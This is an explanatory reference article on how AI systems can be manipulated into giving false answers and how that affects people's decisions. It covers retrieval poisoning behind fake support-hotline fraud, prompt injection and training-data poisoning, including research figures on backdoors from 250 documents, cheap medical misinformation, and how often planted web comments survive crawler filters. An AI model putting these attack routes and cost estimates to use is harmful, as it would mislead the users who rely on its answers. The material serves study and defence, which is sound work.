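# Misinformation from manipulated AI systems and its effect on decisions

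## What a manipulated AI system is and how its answers reach a decision

A manipulated AI system is one whose answers someone has deliberately altered without the user's knowledge, by changing the data it learned from, the numbers inside it, its instructions or the sources it consults. If the altered answers are false, they are disinformation, which is false information spread on purpose. Misinformation is false information spread with any intent, so a person who repeats such an answer in good faith passes on misinformation. This matters because people consult chatbots and AI search tools shortly before they spend money or make some other choice that is hard to undo.

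In the summer of 2025 Alex Rivlin, the head of a Las Vegas property firm, was trying to arrange a shuttle to his cruise ship. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's customer service number in the company's app, so he searched Google. An "AI Overview", a summary that Google's software writes for some searches, highlighted a phone number. The person who answered knew what shuttles in Venice cost and where they stopped, and had explanations for the fees when Rivlin questioned them. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details to this person, who had nothing to do with Royal Caribbean. He discovered the fraud the next day when two bogus charges appeared, then cancelled the card and got his money back. The Washington Post reported the case in *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), and its reporter then found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise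 lines.

Fraudsters can commit this kind of fraud without breaking into Google. They typically write on review sites and message boards that a phone number they control belongs to a well-known company, and software that looks for often-repeated claims picks it up. The trick is older than chatbots, but with an AI answer, the person searching reads the number in a finished sentence and may never open the web page it came from.

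### Four places where someone can interfere

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat window, filters and access to the web. Manipulation can change the model itself or only what the system feeds it.

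Pretraining gives the model its general knowledge. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter it, and run the model through billions or trillions of examples, adjusting its weights when its predictions are wrong. Anyone who can post online can write text that ends up in the training data, though no one outside the company can be sure that a given page will be collected or pass the filters. Data poisoning means placing chosen text in the training data to change what the model later says or does. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Belief manipulation is poisoning that shifts the model's answers on a subject for every user, without a trigger.

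Experts disagree about how easy it is to poison a model's training data. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, says poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The documented cases it lists, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, involved systems that kept learning from new input after release. But NIST also describes web-scale training data as a large target, and the AI company Anthropic, working with a British government institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The backdoor made the models produce gibberish rather than false claims, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the experiment does not show that so little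 text can change what a leading model tells people about, say, a vaccine.

Later training turns the raw model into something that answers questions. Developers show it sets of good answers, then have people rate its output and adjust the weights towards what the raters prefer. The suppliers of those answers can influence the model at this stage, and so can the raters, who in some products include ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a single hostile user who could only ask questions and rate replies. A few hundred such interactions, mixed into a larger amount of normal feedback, could plant invented facts and false financial news that then came up in other contexts. They used models of about 7 billion parameters and their own training process, so it is unclear whether a large company's filters would catch such an attack.

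People who had no part in a model's original training can also manipulate it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train them further and offer the result to others. Businesses often build on models they did not make, and NIST cites experiments in which backdoors survived the next owner's additional training.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the company running an AI product gives the model. Users normally don't see it. A bank might use it to tell the model to be brief and to discuss only the bank's own accounts. The company can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. An employee with the right permissions or an intruder could do the same. Many businesses rent a model that another company made and write their own system prompt for it.

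Retrieval is the step in which an AI system fetches documents or web pages and uses them to write its answer. Retrieval poisoning is placing false content where an AI system is likely to fetch it while answering. Anyone who can publish on the open web or edit the document store that a workplace assistant searches can do this. The false content can even sit on reputable sites. *Une nouvelle arnaque ciblant les voyageurs fait son apparition sur Internet* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that fraudsters have got fake airline help documents onto the sites of universities and public bodies. Rivlin's number probably reached ChatGPT through retrieval too. OpenAI told The Washington Post that many of the pages ChatGPT had referenced for the number seemed to be gone from the web, which suggests that the system took it from live pages rather than learning it in training.

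Manipulating an AI system's answers is easiest in a data void, a subject with so little reliable text that a search returns mostly unreliable text. For example, few good pages answer a question about cruise shuttles. Google's spokesman said that its AI Overviews direct people well to official contact details in common searches and that the company was working on "rarer queries like these".

Retrieval also exposes models to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes a page that contains commands and the model may carry them out. This can happen because, as NIST explains, a model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so the company's prompt, the user's question and the fetched page all arrive as one stream. A false phone number on a page can mislead the system without any commands, because the system treats the page as a source.

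How long a falsehood lasts depends on where it entered the system. An altered system prompt affects answers immediately, until someone restores the old wording. A planted web page affects answers once the system can find it, and its effect fades after the page is removed, sometimes with a delay. Text absorbed in training may take months to have any effect, but then stays in the weights until the developer retrains the model. Falsehoods absorbed in training are also harder to trace. A system that retrieves a page can link to it, but the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli warns in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* that citations and sources vanish once information becomes training data.

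### Manipulation and other causes of false answers

Most wrong answers have nothing to do with manipulation. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces without anyone having planted it, and it can do the same damage as a planted one. The programmer Willison (2024) described a man who found a suspicious number for Facebook support and asked Meta's own chatbot whether it was real. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. As far as anyone knows, the scammer had not tampered with the chatbot. To the victim, this looks almost the same as what happened to Rivlin, but the fix is different because there is no planted text to remove.

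Bias can also arise without intent. A model trained mainly on American text may assume American law when a tenant in Kenya asks about eviction. Some users ask for falsehoods on purpose, for instance to write fake reviews. These users know the output is false and mean to deceive other people. NIST uses "misuse enablement" for getting around a system's restrictions to obtain harmful output, and "integrity violation" for making a system serve an attacker's purpose while others rely on it. This reference covers integrity violations, although the fake reviews may well end up on a page that another system retrieves.

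Records of AI failures do not always separate them by cause. In the AI Incident Database's entry *Google AI Overviews and ChatGPT Reportedly Cited Fraudulent Cruise Hotline*, an automatic classifier put Rivlin's case under false or misleading information, with fraud as an additional category. A count of incidents by main category would therefore group this deliberate fraud with ordinary model errors.

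The cause of a wrong answer matters because a manipulator chooses its subject, which way it misleads and when it appears. Hallucinated errors are spread across many subjects, and most of them benefit nobody. If a model invents a phone number, the caller will most likely reach a dead line or a stranger, whereas a planted number connects the caller to a fraudster. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a system has not been manipulated. A system could answer 999 of 1,000 test questions correctly and still give the fraudster's number every time on the one question the fraudster targeted.

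Whoever ran a political campaign that came to light in August 2026 was also free to choose the topic, the side and the week. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a website posing as that of an American think tank published more than half a million words in nine days, in an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Seventy-three of its roughly one hundred reports appeared within two days, none with a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, traced the site to an advertising firm working under subcontracts paid for by the Israeli government. The site hid who was making the arguments, although government payment alone does not make them false. The word count shows the scale of the effort but not how many chatbot answers changed.

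### From the planted falsehood to the loss

For a falsehood to hurt someone, it has to enter the system, appear in an answer, win the user's acceptance and lead to an action, and the action has to cost something. For a person who asks the relevant question, the expected loss is

Expected loss = P(enters) × P(appears | enters) × P(accepted | appears) × P(acted on | accepted) × L

The vertical bar means "given that", and each step assumes all the earlier ones have happened. L is the average loss among people who act on the falsehood, including those who lose nothing.

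In an invented example, a fraudster has a 50% chance of getting a fake phone number into the pages an AI system searches. If it gets in, the number appears in 10% of relevant answers. Of the people who see it, 60% believe it, and half of those call and pay, losing $800 on average. The expected loss is $12 per person asking. If better filtering cuts the appearance rate to 0.1%, the expected loss drops to 12 cents, and it would be only 40 cents even if everyone who saw the number believed it and paid. Because no probability can exceed 1, the expected loss can never be larger than the smallest probability times the average loss. Making any one step unlikely enough therefore protects people, however gullible or careless they are at the other steps.

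A small average loss per person can still add up when many people ask. If 100,000 people ask the question and lose an average of 12 cents each, they lose $12,000 in total, which may be plenty for a fraudster who spent only a few hours posting.

Whether a falsehood appears in an answer has to be treated as a probability because the same question can produce different answers. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that when security researchers told OpenAI about planted support numbers, the company closed the report as "not reproducible", on the grounds that responses vary from one query to the next. This variation is a poor reason to dismiss a falsehood that appears in one answer out of ten, but it does mean that a single screenshot cannot show how often the falsehood appears.

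Accepting a system's advice is different from acting on it, and researchers measure the two differently. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by asking them. Reliance is what the person does with its advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a user who rejects everything avoids over-reliance but still doesn't rely appropriately. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot seeded with plausible errors and checked how far the errors shaped their finished work. Some participants hesitated and asked a follow-up question, but they still adopted the error because they had put the question to the chatbot that made it.

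People may also consult AI late in a decision, to check a false claim they first heard elsewhere. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported FBI allegations that a man in Oregon posed as a professional football player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document, his false social media posts caused search engines and AI to "occasionally" describe him as a real player. The allegations don't establish that he wrote the posts with AI in mind, so this is a borderline case of manipulation. It is also unclear how many of the women saw such an answer.

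A person can believe a false answer and act on it without losing money. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes a traveller, Marcia Hannon, who rang a number that Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines. She believed the man who answered and signed an authorisation for $4,500, but American Express had already flagged the charge and did not approve it, so L was zero. If a bank refunds a customer after the money has gone, the bank bears the loss, so an estimate of L has to specify whose loss it counts.

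Filling in the formula from published studies can misstate the harm from AI in two ways. First, it can count too much, because the same falsehood often reaches people through ordinary search results, and AI adds only the harm that would not have happened without it. Second, multiplying averages can understate the risk, because manipulators look for subjects where several links are strong at once. Suppose that on nine subjects out of ten a planted claim never appears and 20% of readers would believe it, while on the tenth it appears in half of all answers and 80% believe it. The averages are 5% and 26%, which multiply to 1.3%. On the tenth subject, which the manipulator would pick, the figure is 40%.

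## Why the reliability of information matters to a decision

The expected-loss formula measures only harm, but people consult AI systems because most answers help them. To weigh the help against the harm, economists and statisticians use the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding with some advice minus the expected result of deciding without it. An expected result is the average of all possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* is a classic treatment of the idea.

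Advice has value only if it could change what someone does. An investor who will sell her shares whatever the analyst reports gains nothing from the report, even if it is perfectly accurate. Likewise, a false answer does no harm if the person would have made the same choice anyway.

### An adviser who might be manipulated

Suppose a person is offered an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pays 100, a bad one loses 100, and declining pays 0. Without advice, investing pays 0 on average, so it is no better than declining.

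Suppose there is also an honest adviser who is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 such investments, 50 are good and 50 are bad, and the adviser recommends 45 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. Someone who follows the advice makes 4,500 and loses 500, an average gain of 40 per decision. The advice is therefore worth 40, compared with 50 for perfect advice.

A manipulated adviser who always reverses the truth recommends all 50 bad investments and none of the good ones. Following this adviser loses 5,000, so the advice is worth −50 per decision.

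The person usually can't tell which adviser they have. If q is the chance of manipulation, following the advice is worth

(1 − q) × 40 + q × (−50) = 40 − 90q

This reaches zero at q = 4/9, or about 44%, where the adviser is right half the time overall, no better than a coin toss.

A person could tolerate much less manipulation if bad investments lost 400 instead of 100. The honest adviser would then be worth 25 per decision, because the 5 bad recommendations would lose 2,000 of the 4,500 gained. The manipulated adviser would be worth −200. If q is the chance of manipulation, following the adviser would be worth 25 − 225q, which reaches zero at q = 1/9, or about 11%. At a 20% chance of manipulation, following the adviser gains the person 22 per decision when bad investments lose 100, but loses them 20 when bad investments lose 400.

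The value can go below zero only because the person trusts the adviser too much and follows advice that they should ignore. Someone who knew that the adviser always reversed the truth could do the opposite each time and earn 50 per decision.

Statisticians can compare sources without fixing the stakes. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) credits Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman with a definition under which source A is more informative than source B if a person using A can do at least as well as a person using B in every decision problem. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone who has only A's answers could imitate B by altering them at random. If q is at most 8/9, the honest adviser is therefore more informative than one who may be manipulated, because anyone with honest advice could imitate the other adviser by randomly reversing some of the answers. A risk of manipulation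 then never makes advice more useful, whatever the decision. If q exceeds 8/9, the advice is wrong so often that doing the opposite works better than following the honest adviser.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the person can pay a cost c to find out for certain whether the investment is good. Someone who always checks invests only in the good ones and earns 50 − c per decision. With bad investments losing 100, this beats following the adviser when

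50 − c > 40 − 90q, or c < 10 + 90q

The right-hand side is the chance that the advice is wrong, 0.1 + 0.9q, multiplied by the loss of 100 from a wrong answer. A check is worth up to 10 if the adviser is certainly honest, and up to 19 if there is a 10% chance of manipulation. When q is above 4/9, declining is better than following the advice, so the person should compare checking with declining. A check is then worth up to 50, however high q is.

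The value of checking advice depends on what the advice recommends. If a bad investment loses 400, a wrong recommendation to invest costs 400, while a wrong recommendation to decline costs only the 100 that the person could have made. With a 5% chance of manipulation, the advice is wrong 14.5% of the time, so a check is worth up to 58 after a recommendation to invest and up to 14.50 after a recommendation to decline. If a check costs 30, the person should check before investing but can decline without checking.

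The same rule applies to Rivlin's call about the cruise shuttle. Assume that looking up the number on the company's own site would have been $5 worth of trouble to him, and that a false number would have cost him $768 permanently. The check was then worthwhile if the chance of a false number was above about 0.65%. Experiments can test whether people make such checks.

The calculation assumes that the check reveals the truth. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure, as some participants did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, may take only seconds but can produce the same error.

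### Why average accuracy misleads

Two advisers can be equally accurate and differ greatly in value. Suppose half of all investments are good, and each good one gains 100. A cautious adviser rejects every bad investment but also 20% of the good ones, while an eager adviser recommends every good investment but also 20% of the bad ones. Both are right 90% of the time. If a bad investment loses 100, following either adviser earns an average of 40 per investment considered. If it loses 400, following the cautious adviser still earns 40, but following the eager one earns only 10. For decisions with two possible states, such as good and bad, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that one can compare sources by looking at the two kinds of error separately, whereas an accuracy score adds them together. Someone who wants to sell bad investments would want an AI system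 to make the eager adviser's error and recommend them.

Averages also hide errors that a manipulator has aimed at one question. Suppose that question makes up one in every 1,000 that people ask, and the system always answers it wrongly. If the system is otherwise right 90% of the time, its accuracy drops only to 89.9%. A tester who tried 1,000 random questions would not notice, because chance can move the score by about two percentage points in either direction. The tester would need more than 400,000 questions to distinguish the drop clearly from chance.

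People who ask the targeted question are much worse off than the average suggests. The chance of manipulation is 0.1% across all questions but 100% on the targeted question. If every question were a decision like the original investment, manipulation would reduce the average value of the system's advice from 40 to 39.91, but for people who asked the targeted question it would reduce the value from 40 to −50. A person deciding whether to follow an answer therefore needs to know the chance of manipulation for the question they asked.

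### When many people make the same mistake

If 1,000 people face the same investment decision and each consults a separate adviser who is right 90% of the time, about 100 of them get bad advice. If they all consult one equally reliable system that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that none of them gets bad advice and a 10% chance that all of them do. The average loss is the same, but people who share one system can't catch the mistake by comparing answers.

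Comparing advisers' answers works well when their errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about voting, shows that if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, a majority of them becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. It also calculates that such a panel splits, with at least two advisers on each side, about 61% of the time, so some disagreement is normal among good advisers. A person who sees only the votes also cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

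Complete agreement can even be a warning sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) considered a police line-up with a 1% chance of a hidden fault that made witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he was guilty. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could raise the probability of his guilt to 95%.

The same reasoning applies to the investment. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one manipulated source feeds every adviser and makes them all recommend investing, and that otherwise the advisers are independent and right 90% of the time. If three advisers all recommend investing, the chance that the investment is good is 98.5%. That chance falls to 93% if 20 advisers all recommend it, and to 60% if 50 do. Fifty independent advisers would almost never all agree, even about a good investment, so a shared source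 becomes a likely explanation for their agreement.

Algorithmic monoculture is the term researchers use when many decision-makers rely on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) first formalized the idea in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. The harm depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded the loss in a model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That result is less reassuring when someone manipulates the model, because they choose the shared error for the harm it does to the people who rely on it.

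Consulting several AI systems helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

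In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

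That explanation is less plausible for questions with definite answers, where models also fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the number predicted from the overlap between pairs of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but someone without the answer key would not know which model to believe.

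These experiments measured ordinary errors, and planted ones may spread differently. If someone has altered one company's system prompt, a rival's chatbot is a useful check because it has different instructions. But if the falsehood is on a public web page, both chatbots may fetch it, as Google and ChatGPT apparently did with the cruise number. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that groups of AI agents reading the same feed often accepted a rumour even when they voted on it.

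There is little evidence so far that errors shared by AI models have spread into expert human judgement. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts did not detectably move towards the models' predictions, apart from the movement both made towards the truth. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are more accurate than the models and so have little reason to copy them.

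### Unknown odds and a manipulator who adapts

Real users don't know q. For a single decision, a best guess is enough because the value of following the advice falls linearly as q rises, so users only have to judge whether q is likely to be above or below the break-even point. But they have little to base that guess on. If someone starts with a 5% suspicion of manipulation and the adviser gets an investment wrong, the suspicion should rise to about 34%, so an honest mistake is still the more likely explanation.

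Accurate answers don't prove that a source is trustworthy either, because they can be part of a deception. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from using that credibility to lie. Someone who manipulates a popular chatbot can exploit the reputation its company built, without first spending years giving accurate advice.

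The manipulator in the investment example reverses every answer, which is the worst case. A fraudster selling bad investments would more plausibly make the system recommend investing every time. If bad investments lose 100, following such a system breaks even on average. If they lose 400, following it loses an average of 150 per decision, and the break-even chance of manipulation is 1/7, compared with 1/9 when every answer is reversed.

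Economists have also studied advisers whose interests differ from those of the person they advise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that such an adviser in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that advice tends to be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. *Cheap Talk* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024) explains that the listener learns nothing if the adviser wants the same action whatever the truth is. These results assume that the listener understands the adviser's motives. People would discount an open sales pitch, but a manipulated AI system can deliver the same pitch to people who think they are getting the company's ordinary advice.

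Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, studied a case closer to this one. A firm will make a large investment only if it is at least 75% sure that a country's economy is good, and it starts at 50%. It reads a report from the central bank, but a politician who wants more investment may have secretly dictated the recommendation. If the chance of interference is above one third, too many of the recommendations to invest come from the politician for the firm to be sure enough, even if the bank is always right when left alone. The firm then ignores honest advice as well as dishonest advice. The firm knows the chance of interference exactly, but a chatbot user who underestimates it will keep following bad advice.

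A manipulator may also adapt to the way people check. If checking costs $2 and people believe that 1% of answers are false, checking is worthwhile only when a false answer would cost them more than $200. A fraudster who knows this can overcharge many people by $50 each. Penalties can deter some lies. In Kartik's model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the penalty for a false statement grows with its distance from the truth, and the speaker becomes more truthful as penalties get heavier. But a fraudster who plants phone numbers anonymously may lose only a few hours' work when someone finds one, and can then plant another.

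## False claims planted in training data

A fraudster who posts a false phone number has to replace it each time someone takes it down. A falsehood that a model learns in training doesn't have to be replaced this way, but the manipulator controls very little of what happens after posting the text. To change the model's answers, the text has to be collected by a developer, pass the filters, and appear in large enough quantities. The change then has to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Researchers have measured each of these steps, though mostly in models far smaller than those behind popular chatbots.

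### How repetition changes an answer

In pretraining, a model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. This penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A single sentence hardly changes the weights, but a thousand sentences that make the same claim all change them in the same direction.

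Suppose the training text completes a certain sentence correctly *a* times and falsely *b* times. If the model gives the false completion the probability p and the correct one 1 − p, the total penalty is

−a log(1 − p) − b log p

The training loss is smallest when the model gives the false completion a probability of p = b/(a + b), where a is the number of correct completions in the training data and b is the number of false ones. With 900 correct completions and 100 false ones, p is 10%. A chatbot that always chose the more likely completion would never repeat the falsehood, but one that picked completions in proportion to their probabilities would repeat it one time in ten.

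With a backdoor, the trigger appears only in planted text, so *a* is zero and p is 1 no matter how much other text the developer collects. Belief manipulation has no trigger, so all the accurate text on the subject counts toward *a*. That makes *a* enormous for a false claim about the capital of France, but it may be zero for one about a small company's refund policy, which is why data voids are attractive to attackers here too. Real models depart from the formula because they also learn from related sentences and usually need many repetitions to learn anything.

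Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false statements in continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on new text to bring it up to date. They paired 52 facts with plausible false alternatives, such as Marseille as the capital of France or 78 as the atomic number of gold, and wrote each in the style of news stories, encyclopedias, forums and social media. They then trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of true and false statements. The models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% of the time at 50% false, and over 55% of the time at 90% or more. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly level, so the models were mostly switching from the right answer to the wrong one rather than becoming undecided. The switch was often abrupt, after a long stretch of training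 with no visible change. Some of the altered models could justify the false answer in fluent prose, such as by explaining that helium has four protons.

In this experiment, the new training text contained only statements about the test facts. A real update would mix such statements with billions of tokens on other subjects, and false statements would make up half of those about a fact only if there were few accurate ones. The damage was also easy to notice, because scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell much further than they did after the same kind of training without false statements. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, barely changed.

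Churina and colleagues found that concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialised ones, which suggests that obscure facts are not always the easiest to overwrite. But they used the same share of false claims for every fact, and on the open web a manipulator would have to write far more to reach that share for a famous fact.

### Why a backdoor needs so little text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, and the others got half or double that. At the standard ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The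 researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing an ordinary passage followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens.

Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor by measuring perplexity, roughly how improbable a piece of text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for the attack to work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter models. Success depended on the number of documents, and their share of the training text made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because developers collect text from more places while the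 attacker needs no more documents.

The planted behaviour was gibberish, not a false belief, and the formula above suggests why planting a belief could take more text. Clean text added to the training set doesn't contradict the trigger, but it does include accurate articles about vaccines. Someone who wants a model to tell every user that a vaccine is dangerous has to plant enough text to outweigh those articles.

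Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they state that they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

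### False beliefs in models trained from scratch

In an earlier experiment, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did plant false beliefs. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For the factual comparisons, they always promoted the false claim, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. The planted text consisted of short conversations in which an assistant favoured the chosen side. After pretraining, they trained the models further, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

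The researchers then asked questions that had not appeared in the planted text and checked whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its rival. At every model size, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, even after the later training. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up an area for each. Texas is in fact more than 60% larger.

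Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that belief manipulation can outlast later training, but they tested it only with 0.1% of the training data poisoned. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion tokens, or about 7.5 billion words. They also report an attack that works at 0.001%, but that figure applies only to a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish.

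Medical falsehoods had a measurable effect at a much smaller share of the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical errors. In one test they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. An AI system wrote the 2,000 articles containing those tokens, at a cost of $5. The team's misinformation included a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according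 to NYU Langone, the hospital where they work.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks researchers routinely use to test medical models. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark score would therefore have had no warning of the poisoning. Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer against a database of known medical relationships instead.

Press coverage made the effect sound larger than it was. Tangermann describes the whole model as compromised, which is hard to reconcile with a 4.8% rise in harmful answers and unchanged benchmark scores. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so the figure does not measure how often patients asking ordinary questions would get worse advice. NYU Langone's article suggests that the team had put misinformation into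 GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the team simulated the attack on The Pile.

The $5 cost shows that writing the text is no obstacle. At the same price and length, filling 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training set would take about 200,000 articles and cost $500. But Alber and colleagues put their articles straight into the training data, while someone outside the company has to get such articles there through the open web.

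### Getting past collection and filtering

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often that would work for comments under web pages. They split the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set into three factors:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment extracted | page takes comments) × P(page passes filters | comment extracted)

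With their estimates, this is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The first factor comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4% of them.

For the second factor, the researchers used copies of archived pages to avoid posting anything on real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted question-and-answer comments that averaged 37.5 words. Then they ran the software that developers use to extract a page's main text and discard menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

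The third factor combines several filters from an openly published process for preparing training data. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed an automatic quality check. Multiplying the three rates gives a factor of 5.5%.

That low figure overstates how well the filters defend against planted text, because they discard most web pages with or without it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. If the filters would have kept a page anyway, a false claim planted on it will usually stay there.

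At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, getting 250 planted comments into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. It may be harder than they suggest. The 3.4% figure includes every page with comments, but in a separate count only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. If an attacker used only those pages, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that some sites block automated posts in ways that an archived page does not reveal. The 250 comments are also not equivalent to the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens and a comment of 37.5 words is about 50.

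Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a recent open training set. To reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the archive that takes comments. The comparison mainly reflects how little of a modern training set comes from Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Zhang and colleagues had argued that 0.1% was a practical amount to poison, partly because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of an earlier training set and an attacker could alter some of it. That argument looks weaker now, although a share of documents is not quite the same as a share of tokens.

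Advertisements, which anyone can buy on thousands of sites at once, did not provide another way to plant claims in the archive. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among its more than a million advertising slots. A site normally sends an empty slot, which the visitor's browser fills by running a small program that Common Crawl's software does not run. When they reloaded 10,000 pages with software that does run such programs, most of the advertisements appeared, but usually inside sealed frames whose contents are not part of the page's own text. The little advertising text that was captured consisted of automatic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser.

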